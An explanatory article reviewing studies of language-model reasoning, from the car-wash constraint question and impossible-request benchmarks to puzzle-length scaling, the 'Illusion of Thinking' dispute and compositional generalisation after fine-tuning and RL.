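A company building a specialised product might fine-tune a model on examples in which the cautious answer is always right. The model may then score higher on a test made only of similar questions without getting any better at noticing constraints.

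Selectivity weights both mistakes equally, although their consequences can differ greatly. Someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks to a car wash to have their car cleaned has to go back for it. When the constraint is removed from a question, the correct answer is the one the raters preferred, and the other option would often still work. A buyer should therefore look at the two error rates separately as well as S.

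DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.876, slightly above the human raters' 0.867, but the difference is too small to mean much because the model's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 0.92. The human score is also inflated, because the raters' own judgments determined which scenarios stayed in the set, and the scenarios they disagreed on most had been removed. New raters would probably agree with the answer key less often. The inflated human score also weakens the finding that the other nine models were less selective than people.

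Presence constraints were again the main weakness, with a pA of 0.73 across the ten models, compared with 0.92 to 1.00 for the other families. In one scenario, the user wants new tyres put on their car and the shop is across the street. The models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Frontier models differed widely on the active presence questions. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time. Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models haven't solved the car-wash problem is therefore too broad. There were only 16 presence scenarios, so none of these figures is very precise.

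The researchers also tried stating the missing fact, for instance by adding that the couch is too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the active questions rose from 80% to 97%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. Adding an irrelevant clause of the same length made almost no difference. Both models could usually apply a constraint once it was stated, but had difficulty identifying it without being told.

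### Requests that can't be carried out

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, a July 2026 study, tested a related weakness that its researchers call salience bias. They define it as a tendency to calculate with details that stand out, such as the distance in the car-wash question, while overlooking something the task requires.

The SaliTrap benchmark has 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out as stated. They contain about six numbers on average, which can encourage the model to start calculating. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks for the number of trips, the cost and a schedule. In another, someone plans to study the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam they have already taken. A model passes only if it points out the problem and declines to do the calculation.

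The results look far worse than those on CORE-100. Claude Opus 4.7 came first of the 12 models with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, came tenth with 14.4%.

The benchmark's design explains much of this difference. The researchers kept requests that had fooled at least one of four strong models and rewrote those that were too easy. They acknowledge that the benchmark can't show how often such failures happen in everyday use. The scoring is also strict. GLM-5.1 avoided the trap in 27.1% of its replies, but in another 44.0% it recognised the problem and did the calculation anyway. A user who read the warning might not be misled.

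SaliTrap also has no feasible requests as controls. A model that called every request impossible would score 100%, just as a model that always recommends driving would get full marks on an ordinary test of the car-wash question. The differences between models on SaliTrap could therefore partly reflect how readily they object. The prompts that seem to fix the failure could also work partly by making models object more readily, since the researchers tested them only on impossible requests.

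Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The researchers gave each reply one label. For Opus 4.7, the shares for avoiding the trap, never objecting, and recognising the problem but complying add up to 99.4%. That leaves 0.6% for replies that noticed the problem late, but another published figure implies about 12%. The researchers probably counted the late replies among those that never objected. If so, the headline figures understate how often the models noticed the impossible requests.

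To explain the failures, the researchers returned to the cases in which a model had recognised the problem but complied anyway. They asked four of the models about the impossible premise alone, for example whether an open funnel can hold sand. The models answered correctly in 90% to 97% of cases. The researchers conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but the framing of the request suppresses it.

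This shows that a model can know a fact without acting on it, as in the survey's example of Mary and the mouldy crisps. But the test covered only replies in which the model had already shown it knew the fact, so a high score was likely. The test reveals little about replies in which the model raised no objection, which were more common for most of the 12 models. In some of those, the model could have lacked the knowledge.

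The researchers also found that models did worse on requests with more numbers, but these were different requests and may have been harder for other reasons. Li and colleagues provide better evidence that a misleading detail affects the answer, because they made the detail stronger or weaker in 19 scenarios and kept the rest of each scenario the same.

### What the question measures now that it is famous

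Some later models still fail the car-wash question, although the evidence is limited. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) reports 51 runs in ordinary chat apps on 3 May, of which 21 gave the wrong answer. In March, 8 of his 20 runs had failed, but the two sets covered different systems. He tested each setting only once and used a slightly different question, which mentioned that the car was dirty but not that the user wanted to wash it.

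Extended reasoning usually helped. GPT-5.5 recommended walking with reasoning off and driving with it on, and Opus 4.7 was right when it could decide how much to reason. A scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* likewise attributes most failures to small models or to reasoning being off. But GPT-5.4 failed in both settings, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes, while a smaller Qwen model passed in both of its own.

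Newer models did not always do better. In March, Mistral 3 answered correctly in two of its three modes. Its replacement, Mistral Medium 3.5, failed in two modes in May, and in the third it asked four questions without giving an answer. A June copy of Opper's page of model votes on the car-wash question shows GPT-5.5 choosing to walk and Claude Opus 4.8 choosing to drive. Published car-wash results for newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are hard to find.

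Another IBM scientist says in the same article that the question no longer works because "it's been learned". The results from May and June show that not every model had learned it, but a correct answer is harder to interpret when a model may have seen the question before. Horrocks can't tell whether Anthropic's models passed because they reason better or because they had seen the question in training. A model can also find the answer while replying. On Opper's site, one model that voted for driving cited the published test and named other models that had passed it.

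A wrong answer to a famous question still shows that the model has neither worked out the answer nor learned it. But getting the question right is now weak evidence of reasoning unless the model can also handle variants, as the fine-tuning experiment with Alice's brother showed.

Matched pairs offer some protection against memorized answers. If a model has only learned that people should drive to a car wash, it will also recommend driving to someone who only wants a gift card, and its selectivity will fall. But developers can train on both versions once a benchmark is public, and Li and colleagues plan to release all of CORE-100. Testers will then need new pairs that no model has seen.

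## Generated problems that are longer or new in kind

Testers can use a program to write questions that a model can't have memorised. The program fills in names, numbers and relations at random and works out the right answer. It can also make a problem longer while keeping each step about as easy. A model that has learned a general method should still solve the longer problems unless it makes a mistake in a step, while a model that relies on resemblance to familiar cases should fail once the problems are longer than those cases.

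A high score on a generated test may come from training on that one type of problem, because developers can generate training problems in the same way.

### Four tasks that grow

Besides their trivialised puzzles, Malek and colleagues generated four kinds of problem that they consider tedious but easy for people. In the counting task, a model counts how often certain words, or a single character, appear in a passage. In the logic task, it gets a formula that links true-or-false statements with operators such as "and", "or" and "implies", and picks which of four assignments of true and false makes the formula true. In the word problems, it gets facts such as "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" and has to derive further facts from them to reach the answer. In the travel task, it plans a route between two cities that visits a required number of cities and stays within a budget.

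| Task | Smaller → larger version | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counting | 1 word, short passage → 6 words, longer passage | 100 → 95 | 95 → 35 | 100 → 30 |
| Logic evaluation | Depth 4 → depth 12 | 100 → 35 | 100 → 35 | 75 → 17 |
| Word problems | 1 irrelevant person → 6 irrelevant people and 60 irrelevant sentences | 50 → 30 | 75 → 35 | 58 → 0 |
| Travel planning | 5 of 10 cities → 8 of 20 cities | 100 → 75 | 90 → 5 | 34 → 0 |

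*Percentage of problems solved by three of the models that Malek and colleagues tested. Except in logic evaluation, one correct answer in five attempts was enough.*

The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 hardly dropped in the word-counting tests shown here, but it fell below 40% when the model had to count three or more words in passages over ten times as long.

The drop in logic evaluation is steeper than it looks, because a model that guesses among four options will be right 25% of the time. At depth 12, o1 scored 35% on formulas that drew on 16 different statements and 43% on those that drew on eight. If it guessed whenever it couldn't work out the answer, it solved only about 13% and 24% of them. The samples were also small. The team normally used 20 problems per setting, although some of the logic scores are possible only with at least 40, and even with 40 problems a score of 35% is hard to tell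 apart from guessing.

The task can also grow much faster than the depth does. Depth is the number of layers of nested operators, and each extra layer can double the size of the formula. A formula can have up to 15 operators at depth 4 and up to 4,095 at depth 12, though randomly generated ones may be much smaller. Each step stays easy, but few people would get through thousands without a mistake.

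### What goes wrong in a longer problem

Malek and colleagues examined the failures and named several causes. The simplest is that a model makes a mistake in a long series of steps and carries the wrong result forward. Models also lose track of a changing situation. Most could count one word reliably but did much worse with several at once, and models struggled with events in the word problems such as two people swapping their apples.

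Models also often guessed. On logic questions, they looked for quick ways to eliminate options, which works only for small formulas. In the travel task, they tried a few routes and declared the problem impossible, or invented details that made a route fit the constraints.

Some errors came from copying. When a formula uses only a few different statements, many of its parts look alike, and models mixed them up. When the team named the statements with random 20-character strings, models shortened the strings to single letters and sometimes confused them. Random strings are unfamiliar too, since logic exercises normally use single letters. Counting characters is also hard because a model receives text as tokens, which often contain several letters. Apart from o1, no model solved more than 30% of the character-counting problems, even with five attempts.

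These causes are plausible, but a longer problem usually makes all of them worse at once, so the overall drop can't show how much each contributes. Adding irrelevant sentences to a word problem comes closer to separating them, because it makes the problem longer without adding necessary steps. In problems with one irrelevant person, adding 60 such sentences lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 50% to 20% and DeepSeek-R1's from 75% to 50%. One Gemini model improved from 40% to 50%, which shows how noisy these small samples are.

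The other comparison changed only the vocabulary, in a task where the model had to pick the negation of a formula. At depth 12, replacing letters with random strings lowered o1's score from 75% to 62% and DeepSeek-R1's from 82% to 68%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% with both, and at depth 4 the strings made little difference, so Malek and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that letters were best for every model. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 15% at depth 4, far below its score at depth 12 and below chance. Harder reasoning can't explain that, but the model may have misread the task or given its answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

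### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of getting all n steps right is:

P(all correct) = pⁿ

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 99.9% accuracy, it is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets a model handle problems about ten times as long with the same chance of success. At a given length, a modest gain in accuracy per step can raise the success rate from near zero to near 100%.

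A reasoning model can check its work and go back to correct it, so an error needn't ruin the answer. This breaks the assumption of independence, because later steps then depend on earlier errors. If the model repairs nine out of ten errors, an error rate of 1% per step has the same effect as one of 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. The model has to make the repair before it writes the wrong move into its final answer, because a strict grader will fail any answer that contains one.

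Errors can also cluster. Suppose a model misreads the task in one run out of ten and gets 10% of the steps wrong in that run, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, yet it completes 100 steps correctly in about 90% of runs. The formula can instead overestimate the success rate if a longer problem makes each step harder, for example because the model has more to keep track of.

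*Lattice Deduction Transformers* includes a rough check in its appendix, where Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, was fine-tuned to write out completed Sudoku grids without a chain of thought. The researchers trained a separate copy for each number of blank cells. On a single attempt, the models solved 79% of grids with eight blanks, 56% with 16 and 9% with 32.

If each blank had the same independent risk of error, doubling the number of blanks would square the success rate. That predicts 62% for 16 blanks, close to the actual result, but 31% for 32 blanks, which is far too high. A grid with more blanks has fewer given digits, so each blank is harder to fill in. Accumulated errors could explain most of the first drop but not the second.

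### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which caused a public argument in June 2025, tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of increasing size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. A program checked every move in the answer, and one illegal move counted as failure.

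On each puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them a method for solving the puzzle didn't help. The Apple team took these results as signs of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments had measured things other than reasoning. Claude Opus wrote most of this comment, and Malek and colleagues note that it began as a joke, though they consider some of its objections legitimate. One objection was that long solutions exceed the output limit, which was 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, solving the Tower of Hanoi takes about 41,000 tokens with 12 disks and about 82,000 with 13. Shojaee and colleagues removed all Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks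 in a revised version of their paper.

The limit can't explain the collapse, which began at seven or eight disks, because the list of moves for nine disks needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop on their own before reaching the limit. Chan (2025), in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, found some support for this when he repeated part of the experiment. From nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the solution was too long to work out by hand, gave the correct general method, and then wrote an incorrect list of moves without reasoning about it. This would explain the shorter chains of thought, but not the failures at seven and eight disks.

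Accumulated slips could explain those failures. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and fewer than 1% with nine. A constant error rate would look like a sudden collapse because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A constant error rate would also put the first error early in a long solution. Shojaee and colleagues report that with ten disks, which need 1,023 moves, the first error usually came within about 100 moves. This is evidence against the output limit, as they argue, but it is consistent with accumulated slips.

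The revised paper tries to rule out one version of this explanation. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, so a long answer offers many chances for an unlucky choice. The team had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token instead, and it still collapsed, at eight disks rather than nine, so random choice wasn't the main cause. But the most probable token can also be wrong, and those errors accumulate in the same way.

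Accumulating errors don't explain every detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. If its error rate per move were constant, the number of disks shouldn't affect how early the first error comes. With 25 attempts per size, some of the difference may be chance.

Critics also questioned whether failing to write out a solution shows a failure to understand it. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all succeeded, although he ran only a few trials. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common online, so the models may have reproduced one from memory. Shojaee and colleagues argue for the same reason that letting models use programs would reveal nothing about their reasoning. Chan replies that he couldn't write out 1,023 moves without an error either, and would write a program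 too.

He also argues that the method in the prompt made no difference because the models already knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but had trouble carrying out hundreds of steps. To answer this objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap sides. Supplying a method again didn't help. But that method was to try possible moves and backtrack from dead ends, so a model following it still had to search for the solution. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can carry out known steps.

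The most serious flaw was in the River Crossing puzzle. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The original tests included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Those versions have no solution, but the models received a score of zero for not solving them. The revised paper includes only versions with fewer than six pairs.

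None of these replies refutes the finding that the models mostly failed this puzzle with just three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, and that the first illegal crossing could come as early as the fourth. Neither the output limit nor a long accumulation of small errors can explain this. Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle has no simple rule that gives the next move, so the solver has to search and check the constraints each time.

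Chan noticed that the models did much better with three pairs when he used one of the puzzle's traditional names, such as "missionaries and cannibals". Sometimes they gave the correct solution even though their chain of thought hadn't reached it, which suggests that they had memorised it. Chan's observation supports the concern about memorised solutions better than the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi does, but it is informal and has no published scores.

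The experiments show that reasoning models from early 2025, working without tools, often failed at long series of simple moves and at some short puzzles that need search. They don't show a permanent limit, since they covered only a few models at one point in time.

### Sudoku and mazes six months apart

Later results on other puzzles show how quickly such findings can go out of date. Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4, which failed every Snowflake puzzle in the April 2026 test in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, also failed all 200 very hard 9 × 9 Sudokus and all 200 mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each maze required marking a shortest path of at least 110 steps. In October, the researchers tested three newer models on 50 puzzles of each kind.

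| | Hard Sudoku | Snowflake | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models, April | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, October | 68 | 100 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October | 54 | 100 | 26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, October | 44 | 96 | 12 |

*Percentage of puzzles solved, from the appendix of* Lattice Deduction Transformers*.*

The Snowflake puzzles changed between the two rounds, but the Sudokus and mazes came from the same benchmarks both times. With 50 puzzles, a score of 54% could mean a true rate from about 40% to 67%, but that uncertainty is much too small to explain the rise from zero. Different settings might explain part of the rise. In October, the models reasoned at high effort and could write up to 100,000 tokens per puzzle, but the appendix doesn't give the settings for April.

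Many of the October failures on Sudoku came from token limits or technical errors rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the token limit on 14 of the 23 puzzles it failed, and GPT-6.1 Sol's calls ended in a technical error in 11 of its 28 failures. When the models returned a wrong grid, it usually repeated a digit in a row, column or box, a mistake they could have found by checking the finished grid.

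On the mazes, the models often found a path that was longer than necessary. Each model also returned between 16 and 18 grids in the wrong format, almost always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. These are copying or counting slips of the kind Malek and colleagues described, and they make the maze scores an unreliable measure of route planning.

For comparison, the same researchers trained a tiny model, with about 800,000 parameters, from scratch on 1,000 Sudokus. Training took 13 minutes on one processor. The model solved 99.988% of the 422,786 test puzzles, and in most of its few failures it gave no answer. A task that is hard for a general model may therefore not be hard for a system built for it.

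### Environments with unknown rules

In all of these puzzles, the prompt states the rules. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, instead puts an AI system into small, unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Inferring rules is a different skill from applying them. When the tiny Sudoku model's developers adapted it to ARC-type benchmarks, it scored at most about 36%.

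People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, while frontier systems scored below 1% when it was released. Scores on Sudokus and mazes rose over the following months, so that figure may not apply to newer models.

Scores on these tests can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages the record of what has happened so far. If the same model does much better with one harness than with another, its extra failures with the weaker harness can't come from a fixed inability to work out the rules. The model may instead have lost track of what it had already observed.

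High scores on new kinds of problems also don't show how a model reached its answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes Santa Fe Institute research on visual puzzles that resemble analogies. Reasoning models did very well, but partly by using superficial shortcuts that the designers hadn't intended. Such shortcuts can stop working when the problems change.

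Problem length and harness both matter when choosing a specialised model. A model that passes a test of short cases may fail on a file with hundreds of entries, even if each entry is simple. A score from one harness may not apply to a product that runs the same model in another.

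## Models trained from scratch on known data

Outsiders can't check whether a model has been trained on a particular kind of problem, even when the problem itself is newly generated. Some researchers therefore train a network from scratch on examples they create themselves, so they know exactly which operations, lengths and formats the training data contains. They can then identify what was new about a test item the network fails, and rule out leaked examples as the reason for any success. The drawback is that the network has no knowledge from outside that data.

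### One string, two operations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) built an environment of this kind called DataAlchemy. The 2026 revision covers networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

The networks learn to transform strings of letters with two operations. The first, ROT13, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and continues from A after Z, so APPL becomes NCCY. The second is a cyclic shift, which moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Labels after the string name the operations, and the network applies them from left to right. When the labels tell it to rotate and then shift APPL, it should write NCCY as an intermediate step and CCYN as the answer. (The paper writes this as f₁ ∘ f₂, although mathematicians usually apply the right-hand function first.)

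The order of these two operations makes no difference. Shifting APPL first gives PPLA, and rotating that gives CCYN again. ROT13 also undoes itself, because two moves of 13 places go once around the 26 letters. Rotating APPL gives NCCY, and rotating NCCY gives APPL.

Zhao and colleagues counted a response as correct only if both the intermediate step and the answer matched exactly. The network scored 100% on combinations of operations that were in its training data. It scored 0.01% on a new combination of two operations that were in the training data, and 0% when some or all of the operations were not.

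The 0% for wholly unseen operations was unavoidable. A network trained only on shifts can't learn what the label for ROT13 means, because the label never appears in its data. A person with the same data would fail too. The same is true of the paper's main example of a partly unseen task, in which the network trains on double rotations and then has to rotate and shift.

The 0.01% is more informative, but the network trained on only three of the four ordered pairs that two operations can form. When the missing pair was rotate–rotate, every training example that began with a rotation continued with a shift. The rule "after a rotation, always shift" therefore fitted the data as well as the correct rule, "apply the operation named by the second label", and the network learned the wrong one.

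### When the steps and the answer disagree

Scoring the intermediate step and the answer separately shows what the networks did instead.

| Pairs in training | Pair tested | Step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0 | 100 |
| shift–reverse | reverse–shift | 0 | 0 |

*Percentage of exact matches in three of the tests by Zhao and colleagues.*

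In the first row, the network does the first rotation correctly, as in training, and then shifts. For example, a network trained only on rotate–shift had to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then shifted that to HFCU instead of rotating it back to HUSP.

Even the 0.01% of correct answers seems to be a coincidence. Rotating ANAN gives NANA, and so does shifting it, so a network that confuses the two operations still gets this string right. The same happens with any four-letter string that alternates between two letters 13 places apart. There are 26 of these among the 456,976 possible strings, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the published figure. (The paper's text gives 0.1% in one place, but its tables agree with the smaller number.)

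The second row shows the opposite mismatch, a right answer after a wrong intermediate step. The network should shift first and then rotate, but it rotates first, as it did in training. The answer is still right because the order of these two operations doesn't matter. Zhao and colleagues then introduced a third operation, which reverses the string. Order does matter when a shift and a reversal are combined, and the network no longer gave correct answers.

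So a correct answer from these networks doesn't show that the written steps were correct. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of much larger open reasoning models, in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had little causal effect on the answers to standard mathematics questions.

### Changes of length and format

Networks trained only on four-letter strings got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong. One was given IGLLQ to rotate and shift, and it answered with four letters, TYYV, instead of TYYDV. Changing the number of steps also caused errors. When a network that had learned to rotate twice was asked to rotate AABD once, it wrote some extra letters and then returned AABD, which is the result of rotating twice.

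The layout of the training data explains part of this. Padding every example to a fixed length with blank symbols didn't help the network handle new lengths, but packing several examples into one block did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that packing exposed the network to a range of lengths.

In tests of format changes, accuracy fell as more symbols in the question were inserted, deleted or replaced, and insertions lowered it the most. Changes to the letters and operation labels affected accuracy more than changes to the rest of the prompt. But some of these edits also alter the task. Deleting one of two operation labels leaves a valid one-step problem, so a failure there reflects the change in the number of steps as much as the change in format.

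### Larger models and a small repair

Zhao and colleagues also tested two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B. Both gave random answers at first because they had not learned what the labels meant, so the researchers fine-tuned them on DataAlchemy's data. Both then scored 100% on familiar combinations of operations, but on new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both failed every one-step problem, and Qwen solved only 0.26% of the three-step ones. At a noise level of 5%, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 100% to 32.3% and Qwen's to 10.0%.

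The models were fine-tuned intensively on a very narrow task. The published settings specify 24,000 training steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples. The results show that pretraining on ordinary text didn't prevent the models from learning a rigid template. They don't show whether the same models, before fine-tuning, could have combined the two operations if the prompt had explained them in words.

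The failures were also easy to repair. The networks trained from scratch quickly learned to handle previously unseen combinations when these made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. That is about 70 examples if the percentage refers to all four-letter strings.

Fine-tuning taught the network to join two operations it already had, rather than to memorise answers, since so few examples were enough for it to process hundreds of thousands of other strings. Zhao and colleagues instead call fine-tuning a patch, because they say it extends the familiar region slightly without teaching the model to reason in general. Fine-tuning worked less well on unfamiliar letters. It helped when the new strings were close to the added examples, but hardly at all when they differed in three positions.

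### The bound on test risk

The paper supports its account with a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on test data than on its training data:

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the model's expected loss, or average penalty for errors, on the test distribution. R̂_train is its average loss on the n training examples, and B is the largest loss a single example can incur. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of examples. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The last term allows for an unrepresentative training sample, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

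Suppose each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0, so B = 1. With Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound implies that a model that makes no errors on a million training examples will get at most about 20.1% of test questions wrong. Almost all of that comes from the middle term.

Once Δ reaches one half, the middle term alone is at least B, so the bound is uninformative because the average loss can't exceed B anyway. In the main DataAlchemy tests, the training and test sets have no examples in common, so Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which a perfect model and a useless one both satisfy. Even an informative bound would only set a ceiling on the errors and couldn't show that a model must fail.

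In the repair experiment, if 0.015% of the training data comes from the test distribution, Δ falls from 1 to 0.99985 and the middle term of the bound falls from 2B to 1.9997B. The bound barely changes, but the network goes from almost complete failure to success. Total variation distance measures how much two sets of data overlap, whereas the network's success depended on whether it could learn the right rule from the training data.

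The theorem's factor of 2 is also unnecessary for a loss between 0 and B, although the tighter bound is still uninformative when Δ is 1. The proof of the last term treats the model as if its developers had chosen it before seeing the training examples, but a model fitted to those examples can have a low training loss simply because it has memorised them.

### Networks that do combine operations

*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) had already reported a similar experiment with a very different outcome. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on short strings, with operations that replaced each symbol according to a fixed table, like ROT13. Each task had five positions, each filled by one of four operations or "do nothing", which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Networks that trained on only 30 to 100 of these combinations and wrote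 out every intermediate string could carry out nearly all 3,125.

The variety of combinations in the data most likely explains the difference. With only one to three pairs, a network can succeed in training by memorising which operation follows which. With dozens of combinations, the same operation comes before many different ones, so the network has to use the labels. Network size can't explain the difference, since even a single-layer network generalised in this way.

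However, networks that had learned the operations only one at a time didn't combine them. Networks also had trouble using an operation in a new position if it had always appeared in the same one during training. Without intermediate steps, networks failed even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125 combinations. Ramesh and colleagues explain that a network must then do all the work in one pass, so the layer that performs the second operation must come after the one that performs the first. To apply the same two operations in the opposite order, the network may need another copy of each.

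*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports the same pattern in vision models. Training on a greater variety of combinations helped those models handle new ones, but more data alone did not.

The training method also matters. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used a pretrained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and controlled the content by inventing 25 string functions with meaningless names. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another puts each letter in brackets. The model first learned what each function does. It then trained on some of the functions, either alone or in pairs, and the researchers tested it on combinations of the others.

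| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25 | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | 2.6 at most |
| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |

*Percentage of correct answers on combinations of functions held out from the second stage, from Yuan and colleagues.*

The model learned much less from rejection fine-tuning, which is supervised training on its own correct answers, than from RL on the same pairs. The skill gained from RL also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-number problems rose from about 17% to 35%, although the RL had used only string problems. A model that hadn't first learned the basics of Countdown didn't improve.

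The types of errors, as classified by Gemini 2.5 Pro, also changed. Before the second stage, more than half of the model's failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination altogether. After RL on pairs, it always attempted the combination, and most of its errors were mistakes within a single function. The model still failed about 70% of three-function problems, so it had learned to combine operations, but not reliably.

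Llama had already trained on a vast amount of text, so RL may only have brought out an old skill. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, addressed this by pretraining a network from scratch on simple rules for rewriting symbols. After RL that rewarded only correct final answers, the network solved new problems that it had rarely solved before RL, even with far more attempts. It had learned to merge several rewriting steps into a single valid one. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first and then stalled, because it also produced many invalid shortcuts. RL worked only if pretraining had taught the network to use the simple rules in organised procedures.

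RL doesn't always produce this result. *Select and Improve*, a 2026 study, gave a model chains of three to five algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. RL improved its performance only if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. The difficulty of the starting problems may explain the difference. RL can strengthen only what a model sometimes gets right, and Llama could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts. A model that has never seen a chain may almost never complete one with three parts, so it would earn almost no reward to learn from.

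Most of the evidence suggests that practising skills separately isn't enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), RL on single operations often improved those operations but didn't reliably help with combinations. RL on combinations improved the combinations and largely preserved the single skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure to combine separately trained skills in mathematics.

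### What carries over to frontier models

In a blog reply to Zhao and colleagues, Goedecke argues that their task is computation rather than reasoning, because reasoning involves choosing between options. Reasoning models often write "Wait" and try something else, whereas DataAlchemy's networks learn to write a fixed number of steps and cannot change course. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about reasoning models from these networks' failures, since reasoning models may notice that an answer doesn't fit the question. Goedecke also considers the model too small. That point is weaker, since Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger networks and the two pretrained models in their revised paper, and Ramesh and colleagues got very small networks to combine what they had learned.

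The training data differ even more than the models do. A frontier model is trained on an enormous number of operations in many combinations, lengths and formats, which is closer to the conditions under which Ramesh and colleagues' networks succeeded. DataAlchemy's score of 0.01% therefore can't predict how often such a model will fail on an unfamiliar task.

The controlled studies are more useful as a guide to fine-tuning, where a company knows its own data. A firm might train a model to extract figures from contracts and, separately, to apply tax rules to figures. High scores on both tasks wouldn't show that the model can work out the tax from a contract. *CompoWorld* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that carries out tasks with software tools. One version trained on 1,000 recorded task attempts in separate environments, and the other on 1,000 in environments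 that combined several. The version trained in combined environments scored 17.5% on a banking test, against 9.6% for the other version, and 33.3% against 12.8% on an office automation test. On the banking test, the version trained in separate environments did slightly worse than the original model.

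## What narrow fine-tuning does to reasoning in other domains

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its performance on every other subject, because the training adjusts parameters that the model uses for all of them. Researchers call it transfer when training in one domain improves results in another, and catastrophic forgetting when it badly damages them. Most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on mathematics because a program can check the answers.

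### An audit of mathematics models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models with their base models. They used 12 tests in three groups: mathematics, "other reasoning" (programming, graduate-level science, planning and healthcare exams) and "non-reasoning". The third group covered answering questions about a passage (CoQA), following explicit instructions (IFEval), telling facts from fabrications (HaluEval) and common sense about time (MC-TACO). The label "non-reasoning" is loose, since knowing that a holiday lasts longer than a walk has more in common with the car-wash question than with recalling a fact.

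The published table covers 15 of the models. All nine trained with SFT did worse than their base models on the non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained with RL did better. The two methods differed much less on the other reasoning tasks, where eight of the nine SFT models and all six RL models improved.

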